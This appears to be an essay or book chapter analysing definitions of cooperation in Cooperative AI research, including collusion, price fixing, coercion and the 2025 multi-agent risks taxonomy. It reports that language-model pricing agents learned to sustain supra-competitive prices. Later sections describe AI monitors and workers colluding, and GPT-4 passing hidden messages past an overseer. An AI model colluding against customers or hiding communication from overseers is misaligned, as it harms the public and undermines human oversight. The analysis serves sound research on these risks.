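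Whether the silent GPT-5.4 teams cooperated better depends on the definition of cooperation. They were worse at meeting the dependency requirements, which Yang and colleagues treat as part of cooperation. But Dafoe and colleagues judge cooperation by its results, and by that standard the silent teams did best.

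## How does the definition treat collusion and competition?

A definition that judges cooperation by its results for the agents involved also covers agents who gain at someone else's expense. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperative skills "by definition" improve the welfare of the agents who cooperate, which they call the cooperating set, but may harm people outside it.

### Who gets left out?

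Dafoe and colleagues' first example is crime. A dealer in stolen card numbers can't sue a customer for not paying, but he can earn good ratings on the dark web (sites that hide their users' identities) and take payment in cryptocurrency, so strangers become willing to trade with him. Seller ratings also help honest shoppers trust sellers, but the trade in stolen card numbers harms the cards' owners.

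They also mention rent seeking, in which people work together to take value from the rest of society without creating more of it. For example, taxi companies might jointly lobby for a cap on new licences, which would raise fares without improving the service.

Bidders at an auction can do something similar. Suppose two people value a painting at 100 and 80. If they compete, the second bidder drops out when the price reaches about 80, and the first gains 20. If the first instead pays the second 35 not to bid, he might get the painting for 10. He then gains 55 and the second gains 35, so the pair is 70 better off than if they had competed, and the seller is 70 worse off.

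A country whose citizens become more united may become more dangerous to its rivals. Unlike in the other examples, the citizens need not break any rule or intend any harm.

Dafoe and colleagues list kinds of anti-social "cooperation" (their quotation marks) that productive societies forbid. Students may not share answers in an exam, and firms may not coordinate their prices. Reviewers at a scientific journal may not ask an author to pay for a favourable review, and policymakers may not solicit payments for themselves.

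### Is collusion real cooperation?

Dafoe and colleagues seem inconsistent about whether collusion is cooperation. When they describe firms that fix prices, they put cooperation in quotation marks, which suggests that collusion only looks like cooperation. But elsewhere in the same chapter, they write that buyers or sellers in an auction can "cooperate by colluding", although sellers who rig an auction profit in much the same way as firms that fix prices. They also list collusion among the harms that cooperative competence itself can cause, and ask how a planner might encourage "the right kinds of cooperation", which implies that there are wrong kinds.

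Under the 2020 definition, collusion is better treated as a harmful kind of cooperation than as false cooperation. The definition requires only that agents find ways to improve their joint welfare. Two students who swap answers do this, since both may get better marks and neither loses by the exchange. The quotation marks therefore seem to express disapproval.

Dafoe and colleagues also rely on this reading when they argue that pure conflict is rare, because they count two players who join forces against a third as cooperating, even if the alliance harms the third player.

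### The arithmetic of price fixing

Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Each firm makes either 3 or 4 units, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units produced. A consumer's gain is the most she would have paid minus the price. The total gain across all consumers is half the square of total output, which is 32 when each firm makes 4 units.

| Units made | Price | Firms' profits | Consumers' gain | Total welfare |
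|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16, 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 15, 20 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 18, 18 | 18 | 54 |

Each firm earns more by making 4 units rather than 3, whatever the other does. It earns 16 instead of 15 if the other makes 4, and 20 instead of 18 if the other makes 3. Both firms therefore make 4 and earn 16, although each would earn 18 if both made 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the "cooperative" move is to produce less.

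If the firms cooperate, their joint profit rises by 4, from 32 to 36, but consumers lose 14. Consumers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still buy, which transfers 12 to the firms. They lose another 2 because they no longer buy two units that were worth 2 more to them, in total, than they used to pay. The firms lose the 8 they used to earn on those two units, so they gain only 4 overall, and total welfare falls by 10.

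Repeating the game helps the firms just as it helps the two prisoners. Suppose each firm makes 3 units until the other makes 4, and then makes 4 in every later round. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, a firm that keeps making 3 expects a total payoff of 18/(1 − *w*), and a firm that cheats expects 20 + 16*w*/(1 − *w*). Making 3 is at least as good when *w* ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as for the prisoners. A researcher who learns how to get agents to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma has also learned how to keep a cartel together, and could not tell the two cases apart from the players' payoffs alone.

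### Two possible repairs

One way to repair the definition is to count everyone affected. The firms' deal then no longer qualifies, because it lowers total welfare from 64 to 54. It also fails the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the firms' gain of 4 could not compensate consumers for their loss of 14. Cooperative AI Foundation staff take this approach by including social welfare in their definition of cooperative intelligence.

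However, almost all cooperation affects someone outside it. Suppose two bakers can sell cheaper bread because they share an oven. Their customers gain, but a third baker loses business. If cooperation must leave nobody worse off, sharing the oven doesn't count. If the gains only have to outweigh the losses, somebody has to estimate the third baker's loss and decide how much it matters compared with cheaper bread. Dafoe and colleagues could call their problem "relatively well defined" because they took the set of agents as fixed, and a definition that also counts effects on outsiders loses that advantage.

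If everyone's welfare counts, breaking an agreement can also qualify as cooperation. Suppose the two firms have agreed to make 3 units each, and one breaks the agreement by making 4. The cheating firm gains 2, consumers gain 6.5 and the other firm loses 3, so total welfare rises by 5.5. If cooperating means raising total welfare, the cheating firm is the cooperative one, though few people would describe it that way.

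The other repair is to keep the focus on the agents' joint welfare but use "cooperation" only when nobody else is harmed. This would justify the quotation marks around price fixing, but it would also exclude the shared oven. To include the oven and exclude the cartel, one has to say which harms count. Most people would probably say that the third baker has no right to keep his customers, whereas the cartel's customers have a right to prices set by competition. But this is a view about what rivals owe each other and the public, and anyone applying the definition must first take it from law or morality.

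The answer can also depend on the setting. Two students who compare answers the night before an exam help each other learn, but comparing answers during the exam defeats its purpose, which is to find out what each of them knows.

Counting everyone is an easier repair to defend than restricting "cooperation" to harmless cases. It requires a lot of difficult measurement, but a researcher can say what she would have to measure. To restrict the word to harmless cases, she would first need a theory of fair competition.

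### What competition is good for

Dafoe and colleagues defend competition because it can encourage effort, reveal private information and allocate resources efficiently. For example, two firms that have fixed their prices have less reason to improve their products. In the auction, competing bidders show the seller that the painting is worth at least 80 to someone else, and the painting goes to the person who values it most. If the bidders took turns to win, the painting might go to the one who values it at 80, and 20 of its value would be lost.

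A society may therefore want some cooperative opportunities to go unused. Laws against price fixing, for example, are meant to make it hard for firms to gain together. The firms have mixed motives, since both prefer 18 each to 16 each. Their failure to collude is therefore a missed opportunity under the 2020 definition, even though the public benefits from that failure.

Rivalry between groups can also make the members of each group better at cooperating with each other. Dafoe and colleagues call it one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, and think it plausibly drove the major transitions in biology and human culture. A team facing an opponent of similar strength always has something to improve, and the task gets harder as both teams get better.

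AI researchers have trained agents on team games such as Capture the Flag, where teammates share a goal but the two teams have opposite goals. Dafoe and colleagues' objection that zero-sum games can't teach cooperation therefore applies to contests between two players, but not between two teams. However, agents that learn in team games also practise beating their rivals, and Dafoe and colleagues expect researchers to have trouble training the cooperative skills without the competitive ones.

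### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The founding paper warned that pricing software might make collusion more likely even if firms never communicate. Some of the best-known evidence came out the same year, when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each action will be in each situation.

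In the main experiment, each of two programs chose from 15 prices and had a record of the prices both had charged in the previous round. The programs started with no information about the market and couldn't send messages, and nobody had instructed them to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

They measured the result as a profit gain:

Profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

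A profit gain of 0 means the firms earn what they would in ordinary competition, and a gain of 100 per cent means they earn as much as if a single owner set both prices. In the earlier example, the competitive profit is 16 and the monopoly profit is 18, so two firms that earned 17.7 each would have a profit gain of 85 per cent.

The programs' profit gains ranged from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how they learned and how much they experimented. With one typical choice of settings, the gain was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

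High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a pricing program may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore use "collusion" only for high prices that depend on rewards and punishments. To test for these, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases this punishment ended after five to seven rounds. The forced price cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

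The researchers also tested the programs in settings where collusion would not be rational. When the programs gave little weight to future profits or couldn't remember past prices, most of the profit gain disappeared. This makes it unlikely that the high prices were only a mistake.

Calvano and colleagues describe the programs' return to high prices as a return to "cooperation". As economists who study cartels, they use the word literally, for the relationship between the firms, regardless of the effect on customers.

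However, the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the experiment can show about real markets.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for similar effects among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available.

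Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because her profits are already changing. To separate the software's effect from these differences, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

In an earlier working paper on the same stations, Assad and her co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only for stations with local competitors. Where a local market had exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one of them adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. (A margin is what the station keeps after paying for the fuel, so prices at the pump rose by a much smaller percentage.)

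This pattern fits collusion better than it fits good demand prediction alone, which should also have helped stations without competitors. It also resembles the price-fixing example, where a firm gains from holding back only if the other firm does too.

But Assad and colleagues could observe only the prices, not how the software set them, so they can't show that it punished price cuts as the programs in Calvano and colleagues' study did. They don't accuse any petrol brand or software company of breaking the law. Clark and Ershov, two of the co-authors, conclude only that the software "may have softened competition".

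### Language models as price setters

A firm can now ask a language model to set its prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They told each agent in everyday language to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that its competitor was a machine. Each agent could see the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales, and could write notes for its next turn.

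Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price. They earned close to the monopoly profit when the instructions repeated that profit was the goal. They charged less when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, but their prices were still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues then tested what was keeping prices high. They returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with advice to avoid a price war. The agent charged more than it had with its original notes, so notes of this kind helped keep prices high.

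A merchant who wanted to obey the law might not notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

In February 2026, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The agents' profits amounted to a profit gain of about 43 per cent, roughly half what the Q-learning programs had achieved, but the agents needed only 300 rounds.

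High prices are harder to sustain when there are more competitors or when the competitors are of different kinds. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), the measured effect fell from 36 per cent with three language-model agents to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When language-model agents faced Q-learning programs, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds.

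Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which high prices should be especially hard to maintain, because the firms sell identical goods and every customer buys from the cheapest. If the two firms in the earlier example competed like this, they would undercut each other until the price reached zero. They would earn nothing, but consumers would gain 72, more than the total welfare in any row of the table. Most of the conventional learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tested ended up with prices close to cost.

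The results for language models depended on how the researchers set them up. In one version, each agent set a new price every round after seeing the actual prices from recent rounds, including its rival's. Two such agents could keep prices high. In another version, each agent saw only a summary of past results and chose, every 25 rounds, the probability of charging each possible price. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator would have to inspect more than the model and its instructions.

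When Bichler and colleagues mixed different versions, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it to win customers. The first agent might then briefly lower its price to win some back. This pattern could keep both agents' prices above cost.

Researchers would disagree about whether this is collusion. Calvano and colleagues would want evidence that price cuts are punished. Fish and colleagues use a broader definition, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because it has a specific legal meaning. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) uses both "collusion" and "cooperative behavior" for agents that divided several product markets among themselves.

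Under the 2020 definition, the two agents are cooperating if each earns more than it would by competing the price down to cost, even though they never agreed to anything and their customers pay higher prices.

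## Is making agents better at cooperating good for everyone?

Dafoe and colleagues expect that when many agents become much better at cooperating, the overall effect on people's welfare is usually good. They call this the *Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial*. They recognize that better cooperators can still harm outsiders, as firms do when they fix prices.

The hypothesis is hard to refute with single cases. If one company's sales program becomes very good at negotiating, the gain in skill isn't widely shared, so any harm it does isn't a counterexample. A single cartel isn't one either, because the hypothesis is about the overall balance of benefit and harm. Dafoe and colleagues present the hypothesis as a baseline for further research and support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

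### Gains for cooperators, losses for outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues say the first-order effect of cooperation is, by definition, to make the cooperators better off. They treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They find it plausible that the gains will often outweigh this harm if many agents become better at cooperating, but they say this depends on the social context and the kind of skill.

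A second-order effect can be large. The definition guarantees that cooperators gain, but it doesn't limit how much anyone else loses. In the price-fixing example, the two firms gained 4 and their customers lost 14.

Suppose better skills make two kinds of new deal possible. In this invented example, a productive deal raises the partners' welfare by 10 and lowers outsiders' welfare by 2, a net gain of 8. A price-fixing deal lowers total welfare by 10, as before. Better skills then raise total welfare only if more than five in nine of the new deals are productive.

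This mix gives some reason to worry. Honest firms can already rely on courts to enforce their contracts, so they can often do business without being especially good at judging whom to trust. A cartel can't sue a member who cheats, so better skill at judging partners and keeping promises may help a cartel more than it helps honest firms. But governments also lack a court that can reliably enforce a disarmament treaty, and better skills there could be worth far more than any cartel takes.

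Sharing the skills widely may help. Customers who have also become better at cooperating could form a buying group and bargain with the two firms. But two firms can organise more easily than a million customers who each lose very little.

### How the same skills serve coercion

Cooperative skills can also help agents coerce each other through threats or force. Dafoe and colleagues object to coercion because it can transfer value to whoever is better at threatening, and because it exposes society to violence.

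Understanding another party can help an agent cooperate with them or coerce them. Suppose a buyer knows that her supplier will go bankrupt without an order this week. She could pay him early, which might suit both of them, or threaten to cancel her order unless he halves his price. Dafoe and colleagues note that Machiavelli and Sun Tzu both advised leaders to understand an adversary's capabilities and intentions.

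Communication has the same problem. When interests conflict, an honest agent has to learn how to get others to believe it and how to tell when they are lying, but an agent that wants to deceive needs the same skills.

Commitment can make threats as well as promises believable. Suppose a gangster demands 2 from a shopkeeper and threatens to burn down her shop if she refuses. She would lose 10 in the fire, and he would lose 1 because he would risk arrest. If he can't commit to carrying out the threat, she can safely refuse, since he would only lose by starting the fire. If he can commit, she does better to pay 2 than to lose 10.

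The gangster's commitment is conditional, like the one that helped the two prisoners gain 2 each, but he gains only what the shopkeeper loses. If she has also committed never to pay, the fire leaves the two of them worse off by a total of 11.

Dafoe and colleagues expect research on institutions to be open to misuse too. Knowing how to get people to follow fair rules can also help in getting them to follow unfair ones.

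### When threats help people cooperate

It would be a mistake to remove every ability to threaten, because cooperation often depends on punishment. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, in which each party agrees to accept a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the two prisoners, Row and Column, sign a contract that fines anyone who testifies 3. Their payoffs, with Row's first, are now:

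| | Column stays silent | Column testifies |
|---|---|---|
| Row stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row testifies | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Each now does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and any fine above 2 would have this effect. Both get 3, and nobody pays the fine. (No court would enforce this contract, but a criminal gang might.)

Both the contract and the gangster rely on a threat of harm. The prisoners sign the contract because it leaves each of them better off than having no contract, but the shopkeeper would be better off if the gangster had never come. Comparing how people fare with and without the arrangement distinguishes many useful threats from extortion.

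Consent doesn't cover every kind of coercion that people accept. Dafoe and colleagues mention parents who physically stop their children from running into the road, though the children never agreed to this, and states that keep a monopoly on violence within their borders. So even a researcher who wants agents to coerce others only for good reasons needs a view about who has legitimate authority, which a theory of cooperation alone can't provide.

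### Does coercive skill cancel out?

If research makes everyone better at both cooperating and coercing, Dafoe and colleagues hope the gains in coercion would largely cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard gain little advantage over each other. The gains in cooperation, by contrast, would add up or even reinforce each other. They also think agents have an interest in helping others learn to cooperate.

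The argument holds only if the gains are evenly distributed. Suppose two neighbours are fighting over land worth 10, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to his skill at fighting. If they are equally skilled, each can expect 5, and this doesn't change if both double their skill. If only one doubles his skill, he can expect 6.67 and the other 3.33.

The benefits of cooperation seem unlikely to be spread evenly when some people can afford much better AI agents than others. The Cooperative AI Foundation invites research on how differences in agents' capabilities affect cooperation.

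Even when the gains in skill cancel out, both sides can end up worse off because of what they gave up to acquire them. Suppose each neighbour has to give up 1 to double his skill. If only one does, he ends up with 5.67, which is better than the 5 he would get if neither did. If his neighbour has already doubled his skill, he gets 4 by doing the same and 3.33 by not. Both therefore double their skill, and both end up with 4 instead of 5. Dafoe and colleagues have in mind coercive skill that agents pick up as a by-product of learning to cooperate, which may require no extra investment. But an agent that sees its rivals becoming more dangerous has a reason to invest in more of that skill.

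Chess is also a misleading comparison because training makes a player better at both attack and defence, whereas two gangsters who become better at arson don't become better at putting out fires.

Dafoe and colleagues recognise that their argument works best when coercion only moves wealth from one agent to another, but they argue that greater powers of destruction often cancel out too, through deterrence. For example, they say the world has not suffered more destruction since nuclear weapons appeared, because leaders who have them have become much less aggressive towards each other.

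The example of nuclear deterrence is weaker than it looks. Nobody knows how much destruction there would have been without nuclear weapons, and trade, alliances or memories of the world wars may also have kept the peace. We also can't learn much about the risk of a rare disaster from a period without one. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would still have about an even chance of getting through 70 years without one. A single nuclear war could cause more destruction than deterrence had prevented.

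Deterrence also mainly protects those who can retaliate. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack in war, had no nuclear weapons when it was attacked in 1945. The example of nuclear deterrence therefore supports the claim that equal powers can restrain each other, but it doesn't show that a general increase in coercive power is harmless.

### Have larger groups made life better?

Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller ones that lived by parasitism or rivalry. They cite the major transitions in biology and a similar trend in human history, in which tribes gave way to cities, then to larger and more cohesive states, and finally to globalisation. They take this as a sign that better cooperative skills will, on balance, favour larger and more inclusive kinds of cooperation.

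"Effective" here can only mean good at surviving and spreading, not good for the members. An empire that taxes its farmers heavily and drafts their sons may conquer a neighbouring people who live more comfortably. The empire is more effective, but its farmers and the conquered people need not be happier. Evidence that people in large societies live longer or have more to eat could support the argument, but Dafoe and colleagues offer no measure of welfare.

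The winners' success may also have come partly at others' expense. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. If so, some groups became better at cooperating because it helped them beat other groups, whose losses should also be counted. Larger structures spread but didn't replace the smaller ones, and bacteria and parasites are still doing very well.

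The textbook chapter *Cooperation*, from the AI Safety Book, warns that making AI systems cooperative is "not an unalloyed good". If people and machines end up in different groups, competition between those groups could lead AI systems to favour each other over people. Exchanging favours could have the same effect, since a person may take much longer than a machine to return one.

Machines may also be able to build trust in ways that people can't. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions agents that can read each other's source code, and copies of one agent that coordinate because they are copies. Such improvements would be widely shared among machines but not with people, so the hypothesis wouldn't apply.

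Mukobi and colleagues, who created Welfare Diplomacy, consider better cooperative capabilities essential for good social outcomes. But they say it is unclear how to give AI systems such capabilities without making it easier for them to collude against the people overseeing them.

### Differential progress

One response is to be more selective about which skills to improve. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London, told the foundation in March 2022 that it should focus on skills that reliably raise social welfare rather than "dangerously dual-use" ones, which are easy to use for harm as well as good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence".

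The foundation adopted the idea and now says it wants research that advances cooperative capabilities faster than capabilities that also serve deception, manipulation or taking power away from others. Mukobi and colleagues had a similar aim when they designed Welfare Diplomacy to reward helpful skills more than betrayal.

The general idea comes from debates about dangerous technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credit it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They were announcing the paper *Differential technology development* (2022), which Dafoe co-wrote with four others. The paper recommends influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that risk-reducing technologies come early and risk-increasing ones come late. Governments already do something like this when they favour low-emission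 technologies.

Sandberg, another of the five, gives a much older example in *Differential Technology Development*. In China's Warring States era, the followers of Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare, hoping to make attacks impractical.

These examples involve separate technologies. Engineers can improve carbon capture, which reduces a power plant's emissions, without improving the plant itself. It is harder to improve a skill only for its good uses. For example, a buyer who knows that her supplier is close to bankruptcy can use that knowledge to help him or to threaten him.

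Delaying the dangerous skills would be difficult too. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many parties are involved. All three are probably true of software that negotiates well. In Agent Properties for Safe Interactions, Cecilia Tilli says that companies have strong financial incentives to build agents with certain risky properties, and that the prospects for regulating these properties are limited. She suggests that it may be more useful to ask how to reduce the risks once such agents are in use.

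### Beneficial by definition

The Cooperative AI Foundation's policy comes with a narrower definition of cooperative capabilities than the founding paper's. The paper lists four capabilities, which people can use well or badly. The foundation defines cooperative capabilities as "capabilities that lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments".

This changes what the 2020 hypothesis means by making the benefit part of the definition. Someone using the founding paper's definition could discover that better cooperative capabilities make the world worse, whereas the foundation's definition excludes any capability that does so in most environments.

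Under the foundation's definition, a skill is a cooperative capability only if it is beneficial. The definition therefore can't show that skill at understanding others is beneficial, and the question becomes which skills, if any, qualify. Similarly, if a doctor defines "medicine" as any substance that improves people's health, no medicine can be bad for people in general, but she still doesn't know whether a particular pill is a medicine.

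The definition is still useful to a funder because it sets out what applicants have to show, but it is difficult to apply. Suppose a skill raises social welfare by 2 in each of nine environments and lowers it by 30 in a tenth. The skill does good in a wide range of environments, but if all ten are equally common, it does more harm than good overall. The foundation doesn't specify how to weigh rare large losses against frequent small gains.

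A skill can also meet the definition but leave some people worse off, because social welfare can rise even when some people lose. The foundation accepts that some advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone, and says it must therefore take different perspectives and values into account.

### Which skills might qualify?

Dafoe and colleagues had already asked which capabilities help cooperation more than coercion. One of their candidates is skill at "cheap talk", meaning non-binding messages that the sender loses nothing by sending. They reason that an agent can ignore these messages if listening does it more harm than good.

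An agent that learns from experience may stop listening to a liar only after it has lost something, and one big fraud can do more damage than many small lies. Ignoring a message also protects only the listener. If two bidders at an auction agree by cheap talk not to compete, the seller can't protect himself by refusing to listen.

Other candidates are meant to favour honesty over deception. They include trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, and norms against lying. For example, a buyer would pay up to 100 for a car that its owner would sell for 80. Each could tell a mediator their figure in private, and the mediator could propose 90 without revealing either figure. This makes it safer to tell the truth, but the buyer may still gain by lying. If the mediator always splits the difference, he can get the car for 85 by claiming that his limit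 is 90.

Greater honesty doesn't always reduce coercion, either. If the gangster could send the shopkeeper verified video of himself outside her shop with a can of petrol, she would have more reason to believe his threat. Reputation systems can also help criminals trust each other, as they do on the dark web. Verification and reputation systems probably do more to prevent deception than threats.

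Dafoe and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that *multilateral* commitments, such as legal contracts, may favour cooperation more than *unilateral* ones, which an agent makes alone. This is probably their best candidate. The gangster can commit to his threat without anyone's consent, but a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, and people don't usually agree to things that make them worse off. There are exceptions, such as a shop's promise of refunds, which is unilateral but useful.

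Contracts work this way only if courts refuse to enforce agreements that people sign under threat. Otherwise, the gangster could make the shopkeeper sign a contract for "protection". Contracts also protect only the people who have to consent to them. Two firms could sign a contract to keep prices high without their customers having any say, which is one reason competition law forbids such contracts.

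Several of these candidates are external arrangements rather than skills that agents have. This makes differential progress more realistic, because a court can refuse to enforce a cartel's contract and a website can ban a fraudulent seller. It is harder to stop an agent that understands people well from using that understanding.

Researchers haven't yet shown how well the candidate mechanisms work. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* still lists mediators, reputation systems and verifying hardware as promising directions, citing the founding paper. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* introduces CoopEval, a 2026 framework for comparing mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language-model agents in social dilemmas. Such comparisons can show which mechanisms help the participants, but researchers would also have to measure the effects on everyone else to find out whether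 a mechanism meets the foundation's definition.

The foundation treats this question as open. In its guide for grant applicants, it asks for research on the extent to which beneficial cooperative capabilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones, and on whether particular capabilities do more good than harm in general or only in specific settings.

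## How did later work on multi-agent risks change the definition?

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Its 44 authors include Jesse Clifton, as well as Edward Hughes and Kate Larson, who had co-written the founding paper. The founding paper dealt mainly with gains that agents could make together, while the report classified the ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. This required separating cases where agents should cooperate but don't from cases where they cooperate but shouldn't.

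Hammond and colleagues cover only risks that arise with more than one agent. They leave out the problem of aligning a single system with its user, which Dafoe and colleagues had also placed largely outside the field. They acknowledge that they say almost nothing about the benefits of having many agents, so readers can't judge from their list whether such systems do more good than harm.

### Two questions and three kinds of failure

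The classification depends on whether people want the agents in a given setting to cooperate or compete, and on whether the agents have the same goal.

| | The agents share a goal | The agents' goals differ |
|---|---|---|
| People want them to cooperate, but they don't | Miscoordination | Conflict |
| People don't want them to cooperate, but they do | Collusion | Collusion |

If people want agents to cooperate but the agents' goals are completely opposed, Hammond and colleagues don't count the lack of cooperation as a failure, since no agent could gain without another losing. Collusion is still possible in a game of pure conflict with three or more players. For example, two poker players might secretly signal their cards to each other and take the third player's money.

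In this classification, agents share a goal only if they have identical preferences over outcomes. Two runners who both want the gold medal don't share a goal, because each wants a different person to win. Two players on the same team do share a goal, at least if neither cares who scores.

Even agents like these can miscoordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. One learned to move right, as in the United States, and the other left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating, but they think more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

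The later work on multi-agent risks defines conflict much more broadly than everyday usage does. It counts any result in a mixed-motive setting that isn't on the Pareto frontier, the set of results where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. This includes overfishing a lake as well as wars and lawsuits. One example it gives is GovSim, a test in which 15 language models had to share resources such as a fishery or a pasture. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

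Under this definition, a result is a conflict if it is wasteful, whether or not it is unfair. If both prisoners testify, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each, so the result is a conflict. If Row testifies while Column stays silent, Row gets 5 and Column gets 0. Column has been betrayed, but any other result would be worse for Row, so this result is on the frontier and isn't a conflict.

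Extortion raises the same difficulty. When the shopkeeper pays the gangster 2, the gangster gains what she loses, and no other result would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. The payment therefore isn't conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, and only burning down the shop would be. Yet they list coercion and extortion among their main instances of conflict. They may be thinking of the danger that someone carries out the threat, but a successful threat also does harm, which their definition leaves out.

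Later work on multi-agent risks describes collusion as "unwanted cooperation", because the usual meaning may not fit AI systems. Collusion usually means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, typically in breach of a law or rule. But a simple trading program may not intend anything, existing laws may not cover what it does, and two programs may coordinate without communicating in any way that people would recognise.

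The bottom left cell of the table matters most for AI safety. Suppose a company uses one AI system to write software and another to check it, and both have learned to get software approved as fast as possible. They share a goal, but the company wants the second to look for faults in the first one's work. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on one system checking another. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26 per cent of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-3.5.

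"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also lists seven risk factors behind these failures: unequal information, selection pressures, network effects, dynamics that destabilise a system, problems with commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but no single member does), and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

### What changed after 2020?

Dafoe and colleagues wrote about agents improving their joint welfare, while Hammond and colleagues wrote about agents cooperating to achieve "their respective goals or the goals of those who deployed them". Hammond and colleagues did use the word "welfare", but a footnote defines it as how far a group of agents achieves its objectives, not as wellbeing. The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the 2020 paper also took agents' preferences as given and judged results by them.

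The word "or" in the new wording matters more. Suppose Anna's and Ben's email assistants have both learned to settle meetings in as few messages as possible. They immediately agree on seven o'clock on Friday evening, which achieves the assistants' goals but makes Anna and Ben furious. Whether the assistants cooperated successfully depends on whether their own goals or those of their principals, Anna and Ben, count. Hammond and colleagues can often ignore this difference because they leave alignment out of their subject, but it matters when they discuss agents that share a goal nobody wanted them to have.

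The standard for success also became stricter. Suppose the two prisoners find a way to get 2 each instead of 1, although 3 each is possible. The 2020 definition counts this as cooperation because they have improved their joint welfare, but the 2025 definition still counts it as conflict because both could do better.

A larger change is that Hammond and colleagues treat cooperation as something people may or may not want in a given setting. For Dafoe and colleagues, cooperation was the aim, and its harms were a reason for caution in pursuing it. They put quotation marks around "cooperation" when they described price fixing. Hammond and colleagues don't need the quotation marks, because they can say that firms fixing prices are cooperating and that people don't want this cooperation.

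Hammond and colleagues made collusion one of three main failures and gave it its own research directions, whereas Dafoe and colleagues had treated it in the founding paper as a side effect of better cooperative skills. Hammond and colleagues say that they discuss undesirable cooperation "in contrast to" earlier agendas, including the founding paper. This overstates the difference, since that paper had already covered collusion, as well as coordination between agents with the same goal.

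The higher rank still matters in practice because a researcher who reports that two agents have learned to cooperate must now say whether this is a success or a failure, and can't determine that from the agents' payoffs.

### Who decides what is wanted?

Hammond and colleagues describe markets as settings where "we do not want agents cooperating". This leaves open who "we" are. A system's designers, its regulators and the principals whose agents use it may want different things.

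The two firms earn 16 each when they compete and 18 each when they hold back output. If each firm leaves the decision to an AI agent, whether the agents should cooperate depends on whose wishes count, even though the agents and the market stay the same. If the firms' wishes count, the agents should cooperate, and the competitive result is a conflict because both firms could earn more. But that result is a success, and earning 18 each is collusion, if the public's wishes count instead.

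A strike divides people in a similar way, but readers may not take the same side.

| Whose wishes count? | Two firms keep prices high | Five workers strike for higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| The principals of the cooperating agents | Both firms want it | The workers want it |
| Those who pay for it | Customers don't want it | The boss doesn't want it |
| The law in most market economies | Forbids it | Usually allows it |

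The Concordia contest counted striking as cooperative, which favours the workers' point of view. A test commissioned by the boss might have scored the same behaviour as collusion.

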